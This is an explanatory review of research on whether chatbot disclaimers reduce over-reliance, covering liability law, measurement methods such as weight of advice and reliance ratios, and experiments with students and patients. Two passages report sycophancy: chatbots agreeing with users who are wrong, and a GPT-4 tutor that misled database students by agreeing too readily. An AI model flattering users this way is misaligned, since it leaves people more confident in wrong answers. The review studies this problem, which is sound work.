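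But a wrong drug dose could easily cause the harm that was missing from Liang's case. According to CTILS's analysis of the ruling, the court expects prominent warnings at the right time and place when people ask professional questions that involve their safety, and higher technical standards from services that extend into health care or psychological counselling. A permanent disclaimer under the chat might not meet either expectation. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons consider it an open question what a provider would have to do to avoid liability if a hallucination led to mental harm or a death.

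Other laws limit what a disclaimer can achieve. Under the United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, unlike the court in Hangzhou, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Injured people will have to prove that a defect in the product harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude this liability. It is less clear whether a false sentence from a chatbot will count as a defect in the software, because the directive does not treat information alone as a product.

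### Who should do the checking?

One argument for disclaimers is that chatbots make mistakes nobody can yet prevent entirely, and a company that knows this should tell its users. A patient who has never heard of hallucinations might otherwise assume that a doctor had approved the answers. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. A fixed disclaimer costs a company almost nothing and takes up little space.

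Users are also sometimes the only people who can check an answer. A chatbot can't account for an allergy the patient hasn't mentioned, and a tutoring chatbot can't account for a teacher's different definition unless the student explains it. Users can act on a warning about such gaps.

Critics object that a general disclaimer gives users other tasks that they are much less able to do. A student learning the product rule can follow the instruction "Verify important information" only if they can tell when a derivative needs checking. In the newspaper, the Hangzhou division head similarly urges the public to treat chatbots as aids, not authorities, and to verify their answers in several places. This advice is sensible for a journalist, but a patient who uses a chatbot because seeing a doctor costs too much may not have several places to check.

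Checking answers also takes users a lot of time. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week spent five minutes checking one answer, the total would be 25 million hours, and many people would repeat the same check. A developer can correct a common error about methotrexate once for everybody. A familiar principle in the economics of law is that the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. By that principle, the patient should be responsible for mentioning the allergy, the hospital for its visiting hours, and the developer for a common error about a well-known drug.

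Whether a disclaimer transfers responsibility therefore depends largely on what else the company does. In Hangzhou, the company had to show that it had worked on accuracy as well as displaying warnings, which leaves it a reason to reduce errors. If a warning alone were a complete defence, a company could save money by adding one and spending less on testing. People who missed the errors would then suffer the harm, even if the warning hadn't changed what they did.

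Reis takes the frequent disclaimers and referrals as a sign that developers are aware of the risk of liability. The counts by Sharma and colleagues don't fit this explanation well, because a company worried about lawsuits would seem to have good reason to keep "I am not a doctor" in its answers. Companies may regard the fixed line and the terms of service as enough legal protection, and users may find the repeated sentence annoying, but this is a guess, since developers have not explained the change.

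## How is the effect of a disclaimer measured?

A disclaimer reduces harm only if it changes what people do with wrong answers. Many studies measure earlier effects, such as whether people noticed the disclaimer or how much they said they trusted the chatbot, but these measures don't show whether people stopped acting on wrong answers.

### From the notice to the decision

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 100 patients to take methotrexate once a day, and a line below the answer says that the chatbot can make mistakes. For the line to prevent an overdose, a patient would normally have to see it, doubt the answer, check the answer, find the error and decide not to take the drug daily. If 90 patients see the line, 45 of them doubt the answer, 18 check it and 12 find the error, the line can protect at most 12 patients. These numbers are only illustrative. Some of the 12 would have found the error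 without the disclaimer, by reading the label on the box, so researchers need a comparison group that didn't get a disclaimer to measure its effect.

Researchers who study safety signs use a similar chain. *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* describes a model in which a bottleneck at any stage between the source of a warning and its receiver can keep the warning from changing behaviour.

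Blanchard and colleagues group the later steps into scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their comparison examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. None examined all three. If a warning fails in such a study, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, doubted the answer but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

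| Step | Common measure | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the disclaimer | Asking people afterwards | Some remember a notice that wasn't there |
| Doubts the answer | Ratings of trust | People may doubt chatbots in general but not this answer |
| Checks it | Follow-up questions or websites visited | People may check somewhere the researchers can't see |
| Finds the error | Reports of planted errors | People may notice an error and not report it |
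| Decides differently | Answers before and after the advice | People who agreed with the chatbot from the start tell researchers nothing |

The false memories in the first row are common. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Of those who saw a prominent AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Support for the policy rose by about the same amount with the label (13.1 points out of 100) as without it (12.6), probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A disclaimer about errors might likewise have little effect on people who already know that chatbots make mistakes.

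Records of real conversations give a rough idea of how often people check chatbot answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 replies to chatbot answers that contained something to check. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The figure is rough because it counts people who looked the answer up elsewhere and then carried on as having accepted it, and people who only asked the chatbot "Are you sure?" as having checked. Users questioned answers with disclaimers more often, but chatbots may add disclaimers mostly to answers that people would question anyway.

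### Why lower trust is not enough

People can rely on an assistant even when they report little trust in it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts with this interface and with a more ordinary one. They trusted the model less with the new interface (3.68 out of 7, against 4.22), but they left about as much of the draft unchanged. One participant doubted that everything was accurate but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand".

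The amount of unchanged text is an imperfect measure of reliance. One participant asked several questions to verify the draft and then made no edits, which counts as complete reliance under this measure. The study was also small, and many participants felt short of time, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

A much larger experiment tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel. The warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but did not reliably change how much people thought they were in the right. The title is a little too strong, because the warnings lowered that belief by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, and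 the experiment can't rule out a small real effect.

Even if lower trust reduces reliance, it may do so for right and wrong answers alike. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. To measure that, researchers have to count separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

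### Answering twice

If a student's final answer matches the chatbot's, the student may have followed the chatbot or may already have had that answer. Researchers therefore usually ask each question twice, before and after participants see the chatbot's advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides what to do.

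Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that knowing the first answer also lets researchers compare people's results with the best that anyone could have achieved by combining their own judgement with the AI's.

For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far someone moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

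If someone guesses that a jar holds 500 jellybeans, the chatbot suggests 800, and the person settles on 650, they have moved 150 of the 300 jellybeans between their first answer and the advice. The weight of advice is therefore 150/300, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first answer. One participant in the experiment described below began at 600, received advice of 544 and finished at 4,480, which gives a weight of about −69.

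*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) uses three further measures. They leave out cases in which a person's first answer already agreed with the chatbot's, and divide the rest by whether following the chatbot's advice would have improved the answer.

- *Relative LLM reliance* (RLR) is the share of helpful advice that people followed. A low value means under-reliance.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of unhelpful advice that people rejected. A low value means over-reliance.
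- The *appropriate reliance ratio* is RLR / (1 − RSR), the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following unhelpful advice.

A ratio of 1 means people followed the chatbot as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so their choices showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. A higher ratio is usually better, but it needs to be read together with RLR, because people who followed 2% of the helpful advice and 1% of the unhelpful advice would have a ratio of 2, although the chatbot would be almost useless to them.

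RSR does not show how often people ended up with the right answer. If someone's first answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong and the chatbot suggests a different wrong answer, Bo and colleagues count keeping the first answer as good self-reliance. The original measure, described in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), counts only people whose first answer was right. RSR values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

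### Logic questions and jars of beans

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the contents of two jars from photographs. One jar held 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered each question alone and then again after reading advice from GPT-4o, and they could earn a small bonus for accuracy at both stages. The researchers had prepared the advice beforehand so that good and bad advice came up about equally often. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

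- The control group saw the advice with nothing added.
- The disclaimer group saw the same advice followed by "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", with a remark that the chatbot might not know the full context.
- The highlighting group saw uncertain words in red or pink. Red marked a word or part of a word to which the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink one below about 61%.
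- The implicit-answer group saw the reasoning but had to work out the chatbot's answer from it.

The table shows the results for the logic questions.

| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (RLR) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Wrong advice rejected (RSR) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Wrong advice followed (1 − RSR) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
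| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

The disclaimer group followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and it was the only group whose ratio was significantly higher than the control group's (p = .04). The highlighting and implicit-answer groups rejected significantly more wrong advice. They also seemed to reject more right advice, but those differences were not significant.

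This is a good result for such a simple measure, but people with the disclaimer still followed wrong advice 44% of the time. The evidence for the improvement is also fairly weak. Neither RLR (p = .2) nor RSR (p = .05) passed the researchers' threshold by itself. Each group had about 100 people answering two questions, so the increase in RSR amounts to roughly ten answers. The p-value of .04 is the lowest of twelve tests of the ratio across both tasks, and one such result could easily occur by chance.

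Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all four groups, participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own and 46.1% after the chatbot's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the chatbot had it. A disclaimer can improve the ratio without much effect on accuracy, partly because someone who rejects wrong advice may keep another wrong answer.

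The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Here the researchers had to choose how far someone must move towards the advice before it counts as reliance. In the control group, people followed 85% of the unhelpful advice if any movement counted, 61% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32% if they had to adopt it almost completely. By the strictest definition, the disclaimer raised RSR from 0.68 to 0.79 (p = .02), but RLR fell from 0.47 to 0.39. That fall was not significant, but it may mean the disclaimer made people more cautious about all the advice.

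One possible reason for the difference is that people can check a logic argument by rereading the question, but they can't see the beans in the middle of the jar in a photograph. In both tasks, people saw a disclaimer with an instruction to verify the advice, but the researchers asked them not to consult outside sources. The experiment therefore can't show whether a disclaimer leads people to consult a textbook or a pharmacist, as it is meant to in ordinary use.

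Participants' opinions of the advice would not have predicted these results well. Highlighting was the only intervention that significantly lowered ratings of the advice's accuracy, but it did not significantly improve the ratio in either task. On the logic questions, people across the four groups also gained more confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the chatbot than when they made the right one. The disclaimer helped somewhat, as it was the only condition in which people who followed the advice gained significantly less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

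Participants answered before consulting the chatbot, which makes people think about the problem. Many students and patients go straight to the chatbot, so over-reliance may be higher outside the laboratory. The disclaimer was also new to the participants, who saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one they see every day. Blanchard and colleagues report that other experiments with general disclaimers have had weaker and more mixed results.

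### How much is an avoided error worth?

The ratio alone doesn't show whether a measure does more good than harm, because that also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. On the logic questions, for example, highlighting made participants 18 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and 14 points less likely to follow right advice. About half the advice in the experiment was wrong, and at that rate the trade-off looks reasonable.

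Now suppose the chatbot is wrong in only 5% of its disagreements with the user. Out of 1,000 disagreements, it is wrong in 50 and right in 950.

- Errors people no longer follow: 50 × 0.18 = 9
- Good answers people now reject: 950 × 0.14 = 133

Highlighting would do more good than harm only if following an error did more than about 15 times (133/9) as much harm as missing a good answer. This figure is only an illustration. The drop in RLR was not significant (p = .1), so the true loss of good answers could be much smaller or larger. People might also behave differently with a chatbot that was usually right.

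More generally, if *w* is the share of disagreements in which the chatbot is wrong, the break-even cost is

(1 − *w*) / *w* × (fall in RLR) / (rise in RSR).

If the chatbot is wrong in 1% of disagreements, the same calculation gives about 77. It gives about 14 for the disclaimer on the jars, with the strictest definition of reliance and 5% wrong advice, which is nearly the same as for highlighting on the logic questions. The disclaimer on the logic questions had no such trade-off, since both measures improved.

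A factor of 15 is plausible for some medical questions. Someone who rejects the correct methotrexate schedule might lose only a few minutes phoning a pharmacist, whereas taking the drug daily could be fatal. But if the correct advice is to call an ambulance, rejecting it could be just as dangerous as following an error. For a homework exercise, ignoring a right solution might be about as bad as copying a wrong one, in which case highlighting would do more harm than good.

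How often the chatbot is wrong when it disagrees with a user also depends on the user. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, its mistakes are unrelated to the user's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. A specialist who is right 90% of the time alone would disagree with it in 14.5% of cases, and the chatbot would be wrong in about a third of those. If the user were a beginner who is right 30% of the time alone, the chatbot would be wrong in only 7% of disagreements. With the same changes in behaviour, highlighting would do more good than harm for the specialist if an error did more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a missed good answer. For the beginner, an error would have to do more than about 10 times as much harm.

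## Do general disclaimers change what people do with AI answers?

The disclaimer in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment seemed to help people with the logic questions. Other tests of general disclaimers have mostly found smaller effects, or none distinguishable from chance. Most of these tests measured what people thought of an answer, and the few that recorded what people did with it were too small to rule out a useful effect.

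### Medical students and ambiguous cases

The bottom of the ChatGPT window carries the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The researchers then showed feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that always disagreed with the student and gave reasons for the other diagnosis. A randomly chosen group saw the warning prominently with the feedback. All the students could then change their diagnosis.

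Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean the warning made no difference. Given the 15.3% rate without the warning, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 8% to 32% with it. The warning could therefore have halved or doubled the rate of changed diagnoses, so "fail" in the title is too strong.

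The interval is wide because few students followed the advice in either group. If every student judged all three cases, the researchers recorded 558 decisions and fewer than 90 changes. A trial would need roughly 600 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third reduction in changes, from 15.3% to about 10%. This trial had about 280 in each group, and they were not all independent because the same student made up to three of them.

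The trial tested whether a warning makes people less willing to take a chatbot's advice in general, but it could not test whether a warning helps them reject bad advice. Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, so none of the advice was clearly bad and a student who switched was not making a mistake. If a case had one right answer and the chatbot got it wrong, a student who took the warning seriously could reread the test results and find the error.

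The warning may have led a few more students to argue with the chatbot's advice, even though it didn't change their decisions. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 51% of those without it (p = .059).

### A tutor that misled its students

In the Toronto classroom experiment mentioned earlier, the AI's advice was often wrong, though the researchers had not planned this. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave students in an upper-year database course a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment that earned bonus marks. The 199 students who completed it answered the first question alone and then again with the tutor's help. The question had several options to tick, including "None of these". Students tended to ask whether a particular option was correct, and the researchers think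 the tutor agreed too readily.

Students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they consulted the tutor, while their confidence in the answer rose by an average of 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Their confidence rose even though, before the experiment, their average agreement that chatbots' answers are accurate and reliable was only 3.15 out of 7.

The researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply to some students by mentioning its limitations and asking them to be careful about its accuracy. The table compares these students with those whose tutor had no such instruction.

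| | With disclaimer | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Number of options changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Change in confidence about the topic (7-point scale) | −0.44 | −0.72 | .24 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | .03 |

According to the abstract, disclaimers "may effectively mitigate" over-reliance, but in the discussion the "may" is gone and disclaimers are credited with improving performance. The results don't justify this. Scores fell in both groups, and the difference between them had a p-value of .06, above the usual .05 threshold. With about 100 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly zero to 0.18 of a mark. Still, if the true difference is in the middle of that range, the disclaimer prevented nearly two thirds of the loss, which would be a good result for a measure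 so easy to add.

The longer messages fit this more hopeful reading. Bo, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the disclaimers may have led students to add more of their own reasoning and detail. In one conversation from the disclaimer group, the student challenged the tutor's first answer with further questions. The student was trying to verify the answer, although asking the same chatbot again is a weak check.

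Unlike the fixed line under a chat window, this disclaimer appeared in every reply, where students were already reading, and the tutor worded it to suit the conversation. The instruction to include it was part of the same prompt that governed the rest of the tutor's answers, so it may also have made the explanations more cautious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the disclaimer from the effect of more cautious explanations. The result is therefore better evidence for putting warnings in answers than for the permanent line that replaced them. Sharma and colleagues found that developers' models had almost stopped including such warnings in answers to health questions.

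The experiment also can't show whether the disclaimer caused under-reliance. Any reluctance to follow the tutor would protect people's marks on a question where it mostly misled them, but might lower their marks on a question it answered well.

### Lower trust, same influence

A much longer warning can make people trust AI less without weakening the effect of a false text they then read. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) showed this in two online experiments with 1,223 American adults. Most participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had ChatGPT draft the article. A control group read something harmless. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with claims about the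 theory and how much they trusted AI-generated text in general.

In the first experiment, one group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article. Another group first read a 174-word warning that AI can repeat human biases and make things up. For the second experiment, the researchers added invented experts and statistics to the article and lengthened the warning to 301 words. They also tested a 77-word correction, shown after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The table compares each of these groups with one that read the article, attributed to ChatGPT, with nothing added.

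| What readers saw | Experiment | Trust in AI text | Agreement with the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's one-line disclaimer | 1 | No significant change | No significant change |
| 174-word warning | 1 | Lower | No significant change |
| 301-word warning | 2 | Lower | No significant change (p = .07) |
| 77-word correction | 2 | No significant change | Lower |
| 301-word warning and correction | 2 | Lower | Lower, with no significant difference from the control group |

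The one-line disclaimer did not even significantly lower trust, though the evidence on that point is weak. There is better evidence that it did not affect agreement. Spearing and colleagues calculated that their data were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no such effect as if it had one. But each group had only about 100 people, so a very small effect is still possible.

The results for the long warning are less clear than they look in the table. In the second experiment, agreement was somewhat lower with the warning than without it, and the difference between the warning and the correction was not significant. These results don't show that only corrections work. The strongest result is for the two together, which reduced agreement more than either did alone.

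These experiments measured opinions about tax policy, not decisions. The researchers chose the subject partly because false health claims could have harmed the participants. Someone who half believes an article on economics doesn't have to act on it, but a patient who is told the wrong dose has to decide whether to take the tablet. The participants also read a finished article rather than asking a chatbot questions.

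### What readers think of a text with a notice

Several other experiments asked only for ratings, so they show at most whether a disclaimer changes how readers judge the answer or the chatbot.

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, asked 508 German adults in October 2023 to imagine that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen with nanoparticles. The participants then read a conversation in which a fictitious chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions on the subject. About half first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Those who saw it rated the chatbot slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

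Going by the effect sizes that Greussing and colleagues report, people's existing attitudes toward chatbots accounted for about 23% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings, and the disclaimer for about 0.5%. The chatbot's information was correct, however, so if the disclaimer had lowered the ratings as the researchers predicted, it would have made readers doubt good advice.

*Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three more experiments, with 341, 409 and 512 people. Participants saw an introduction to the technology, then read articles supposedly written by AI, alone or together with a human. The "basic" introduction only described the technology, while others stressed its strengths or its limitations. According to the full paper, which is part of Henestrosa's dissertation *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025), none of the introductions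 clearly affected how credible people found the articles. Their effect on the author's credibility was small and inconsistent. In the second experiment, the introduction about limitations made the AI author seem less credible if it had written the article alone, but not if a human had checked and revised it. In the third, an introduction about limitations made the author seem more credible.

Only the third experiment included a group with no introduction, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that read the basic version. This is a weak test of a warning, because the basic version explained what a language model is without saying that it makes errors, which is closer to an AI label than to a disclaimer. The first two experiments also date from 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many participants had probably never used such a tool.

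An AI label can apparently do some harm. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had 433 people in China rate the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written the posts in the style of the social network Weibo, basing four on accurate information and four on rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random for each person, had a red notice at the top saying that a check had detected AI-generated content. The notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the ratings of false ones.

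Lin and Zhang suggest, but did not test, that the label makes people think of machines as objective and cold. The first association would make false claims that sound factual more believable, and the second would make careful explanations less believable. A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of their own judgement and moved their ratings towards the middle. They had chosen false posts that readers in a pilot study found hard to believe, with average scores between 1.5 and 2.5, so those ratings had more room to rise than to fall. Either way, the label made it harder for people to tell true posts from false ones. The label did not mention errors, so the result applies to rules that require AI labels, but not directly to disclaimers.

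The effect of a label can also depend on what it is attached to. For *See, trust, and interact* (2026), Chen, Lai and colleagues used an eye tracker in June 2025 to record where 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, looked while reading social media posts. Some posts had replies from an AI account, and others were news items with AI-generated pictures. A short label raised pupils' trust in the AI account and their willingness to talk to it, but lowered their trust in the news. Pupils spent less time looking at a longer label on the pictures, which included an instruction to "carefully discern", than at the short one, but the longer label still made them less willing to share the news.

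Only 54 pupils completed valid questionnaires, fewer than 20 per group on average. Because the groups were small and Chen and colleagues compared many outcomes, some of the differences they found are likely due to chance. They also did not measure whether any pupil followed wrong advice. Their most useful finding for chatbot design may be that the label people looked at longest was not the one that made them most cautious about sharing.

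Very few of these studies tested both right and wrong content and reported the effects separately. Lin and Zhang did, but they tested a label. Spearing's experiments used a false article, the Toronto study used a mostly misleading tutor, and the sunscreen study used correct advice. Each could therefore show only one side of appropriate reliance, either whether people reject wrong content or whether they accept right content.

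### Why might a disclaimer do so little?

Researchers have suggested several reasons for the weak effects, and the right remedy depends on which of them are correct. A larger notice might help someone who overlooked the first one, but it would not help someone who read it and had no way to check the answer.

Disclaimers may have little effect because people don't notice them. Greussing and colleagues tested this most directly. In their experiment, 55% of participants failed a question about whether anyone had told them about the chatbot's data sources. The disclaimer still had no significant effect when the researchers excluded those people. The remaining 230 or so were too few to detect a small effect reliably, but there was no sign that the disclaimer worked well on people who had noticed it. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle were stricter and excluded everyone who could not recall which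 introduction they had read, including 284 people in the first experiment. The effects were still small among the remaining readers, who had paid attention.

People probably overlook the disclaimer more often in ordinary use than in experiments. Participants in an experiment have been asked to read the page, while a parent looking up a child's fever at night will go straight to the answer. The studies show that noticing a disclaimer is not enough, but they don't show how many people notice one at home.

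**Habituation.** People may stop responding to a notice they have seen many times. Bo, Kumar and colleagues warn that the effect of their disclaimer might wear off, but they studied only one assignment. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, claims to have found evidence of habituation in a survey of 52 people, who rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top, and others had none. For texts about AI, people rated the banner's influence at 3.11 out of 5 on average, supposedly less than the influence of having no disclaimer, which they rated at 3.12.

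We can't conclude anything from a difference of 0.01. The 3.12 is more interesting because it means people reported being moderately influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there. Like the false memories of AI labels described earlier, this suggests that people can't reliably report how a notice affects them. Todkar also did not track whether responses weakened with repetition, which is necessary to test for habituation.

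Differences in wording between experiments offer a little indirect evidence that people get used to disclaimers and stop heeding them. Kıyak and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues used ChatGPT's own disclaimer, which many participants had probably seen before, and found no significant effect. The two experiments with more promising results, the one in Toronto and the one by Bo, Wan and Anderson, used a less familiar reminder to check the advice, placed within the advice or right after it. Familiarity could explain the difference, but so could the reminder's position, its instruction to do something, or the fact that the advice in those two experiments was often wrong. An experiment could separate familiarity from the other explanations by showing the same familiar and unfamiliar disclaimers to new and long-standing users.

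A warning may have little effect if people already discount what a chatbot tells them, which is how Kıyak and colleagues explain their result. Their main evidence is the weight of advice, which averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice. But that measure suits numerical answers, where people can move partway toward the advice. A student choosing between two diagnoses can only stay or switch, so the 0.15 appears to be the share of diagnoses that students changed. That share may be low because students distrust ChatGPT, or because they had just chosen a diagnosis that the case supported and might have resisted a professor as well. The trial had no group that received the same advice from a human.

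This explanation doesn't fit the Toronto students well. They also reported little trust in chatbots at the start, yet they gave wrong answers after following the tutor and became more confident. Reliance may therefore still have room to fall among people who report little trust. A better test would compare how a warning affects people who trust chatbots a lot and people who hardly trust them at all. Greussing and colleagues reported no significant evidence that prior attitudes changed the disclaimer's effect, but they measured a rating, not what people did with the answers.

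**Disclaimers can make a chatbot seem honest.** People may trust a chatbot more when it admits its limits, just as they may trust a builder more about the roof if he admits he is no good at plumbing. One person in Todkar's survey said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence. The main experimental evidence comes from the third experiment by Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, where the author seemed more credible after participants read about the limitations of AI.

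That experiment gives only weak support. The text about AI's strengths also raised the author's credibility, even though it admitted no weaknesses. Perhaps any detailed information about a technology makes it seem more familiar. The texts also introduced the article rather than forming part of it, so they did not read as the AI's own statements about itself. Blanchard and colleagues say no one has studied whether people find disclaimers from an organisation's chatbot credible or manipulative, or how this affects their scepticism.

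Spearing and colleagues' long warning lowered trust without significantly reducing the article's influence. They think this may be because readers became more suspicious of AI but did not know enough economics to find the flaws. The second experiment fits this explanation, because agreement fell when the correction told readers about some of the flaws, and fell furthest when they had also read the warning.

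But the correction also told people that the article was misleading, so they could reject it without examining its arguments. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to vary the warning and the means of checking separately. For example, half the students could have a textbook open at the right page, and half of each group could see the disclaimer. If the obstacle is that people can't check answers, the disclaimer should mainly help the students with the textbook.

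Spearing and colleagues also suggest that a warning about the source may work best for people with moderate knowledge, because beginners can't find the errors and experts will find them without a warning. In a calculus course, a student who knows the product rule but doesn't apply it automatically could catch the wrong derivative of x² sin x if a warning prompted a second look. None of the experiments here tested this idea, but if it is true, general disclaimers are least useful to the patients and beginners who need more protection than anyone else.

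Some students don't think checking the answers is their job. When Bo, Kumar and colleagues asked students for comments, one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes "are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". Others asked for textbook references or accuracy figures. Several said they would trust the tutor if their instructor approved it, but no student mentioned the disclaimer.

Greussing and colleagues also suggest that they may have found this result because the disclaimer was too general. Other researchers have therefore turned to more specific notices, such as structured risk information.

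### The review's verdict and the missing field studies

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings show the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures in the studies they reviewed, although these warnings are among the easiest to introduce. They advise organisations not to assume that telling users to be sceptical or check answers will make them do so.

This is a fair description of the evidence, but there isn't much evidence. Only three of the 18 studies in their comparison tested a general disclaimer: Kıyak and colleagues, Spearing and colleagues, and Bo, Wan and Anderson. One used ambiguous cases, another measured opinions, and the third found an improvement on one of two tasks. The Toronto experiment is not among the 18. Including it would make the evidence a little more favourable to disclaimers, particularly those in the answer itself. So the research supports expecting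 little from a general disclaimer, but it doesn't show that disclaimers never work.

The larger gap is in ordinary use, where Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies. Of the experiments described here, the Toronto one comes closest to ordinary use because the students were doing graded work in a real course, but it covered only one assignment. None of the experiments followed people who saw the same disclaimer every day for months, or recorded health outcomes such as whether patients took a wrong dose or went to hospital too late.

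A field trial of health outcomes would have to be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that one health conversation in 10,000 leads to harm and that a disclaimer prevents a tenth of those cases. A trial would need about 15 million conversations with the disclaimer and 15 million without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A university could not run a trial that large. OpenAI could reach that number within days, but it usually doesn't learn what happened to the person afterwards.

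Whether users check answers would be easier to study. A company could show the disclaimer to a random half of its users, compare how often each half opens a source or questions an answer, and see whether the difference fades over several months. It could not ethically plant errors in real health advice, but if it discovered that its chatbot had been giving a wrong answer to a common question, it could check how often users with and without the disclaimer had challenged that answer. Removing the disclaimer for the other half would carry a legal risk, since the court in Hangzhou counted prominent warnings among its reasons for clearing the company in that case.

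## Do specific warnings, stated doubt and sources work better?

People can't tell from a general disclaimer what kind of mistake to expect or which answers are wrong. Researchers have therefore tried warning people about particular risks and adding cues to individual answers, such as stated doubt and links to sources. Detailed warnings lowered trust, but the main study of them did not measure whether people stopped following wrong advice. Stated doubt and sources reduced over-reliance in experiments, although people still followed many wrong answers.

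### Warnings about particular risks

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups to compare the standard disclaimer with a much fuller warning. One group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four first worked through cards that each named and briefly explained a risk, showed a chatbot conversation about health in which it arose, and explained what was wrong with the answer. Two of these groups read about general risks of language models and two about risks specific to health. One group in each pair also read how the models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities. All five groups then read the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness, and answered questions about trust.

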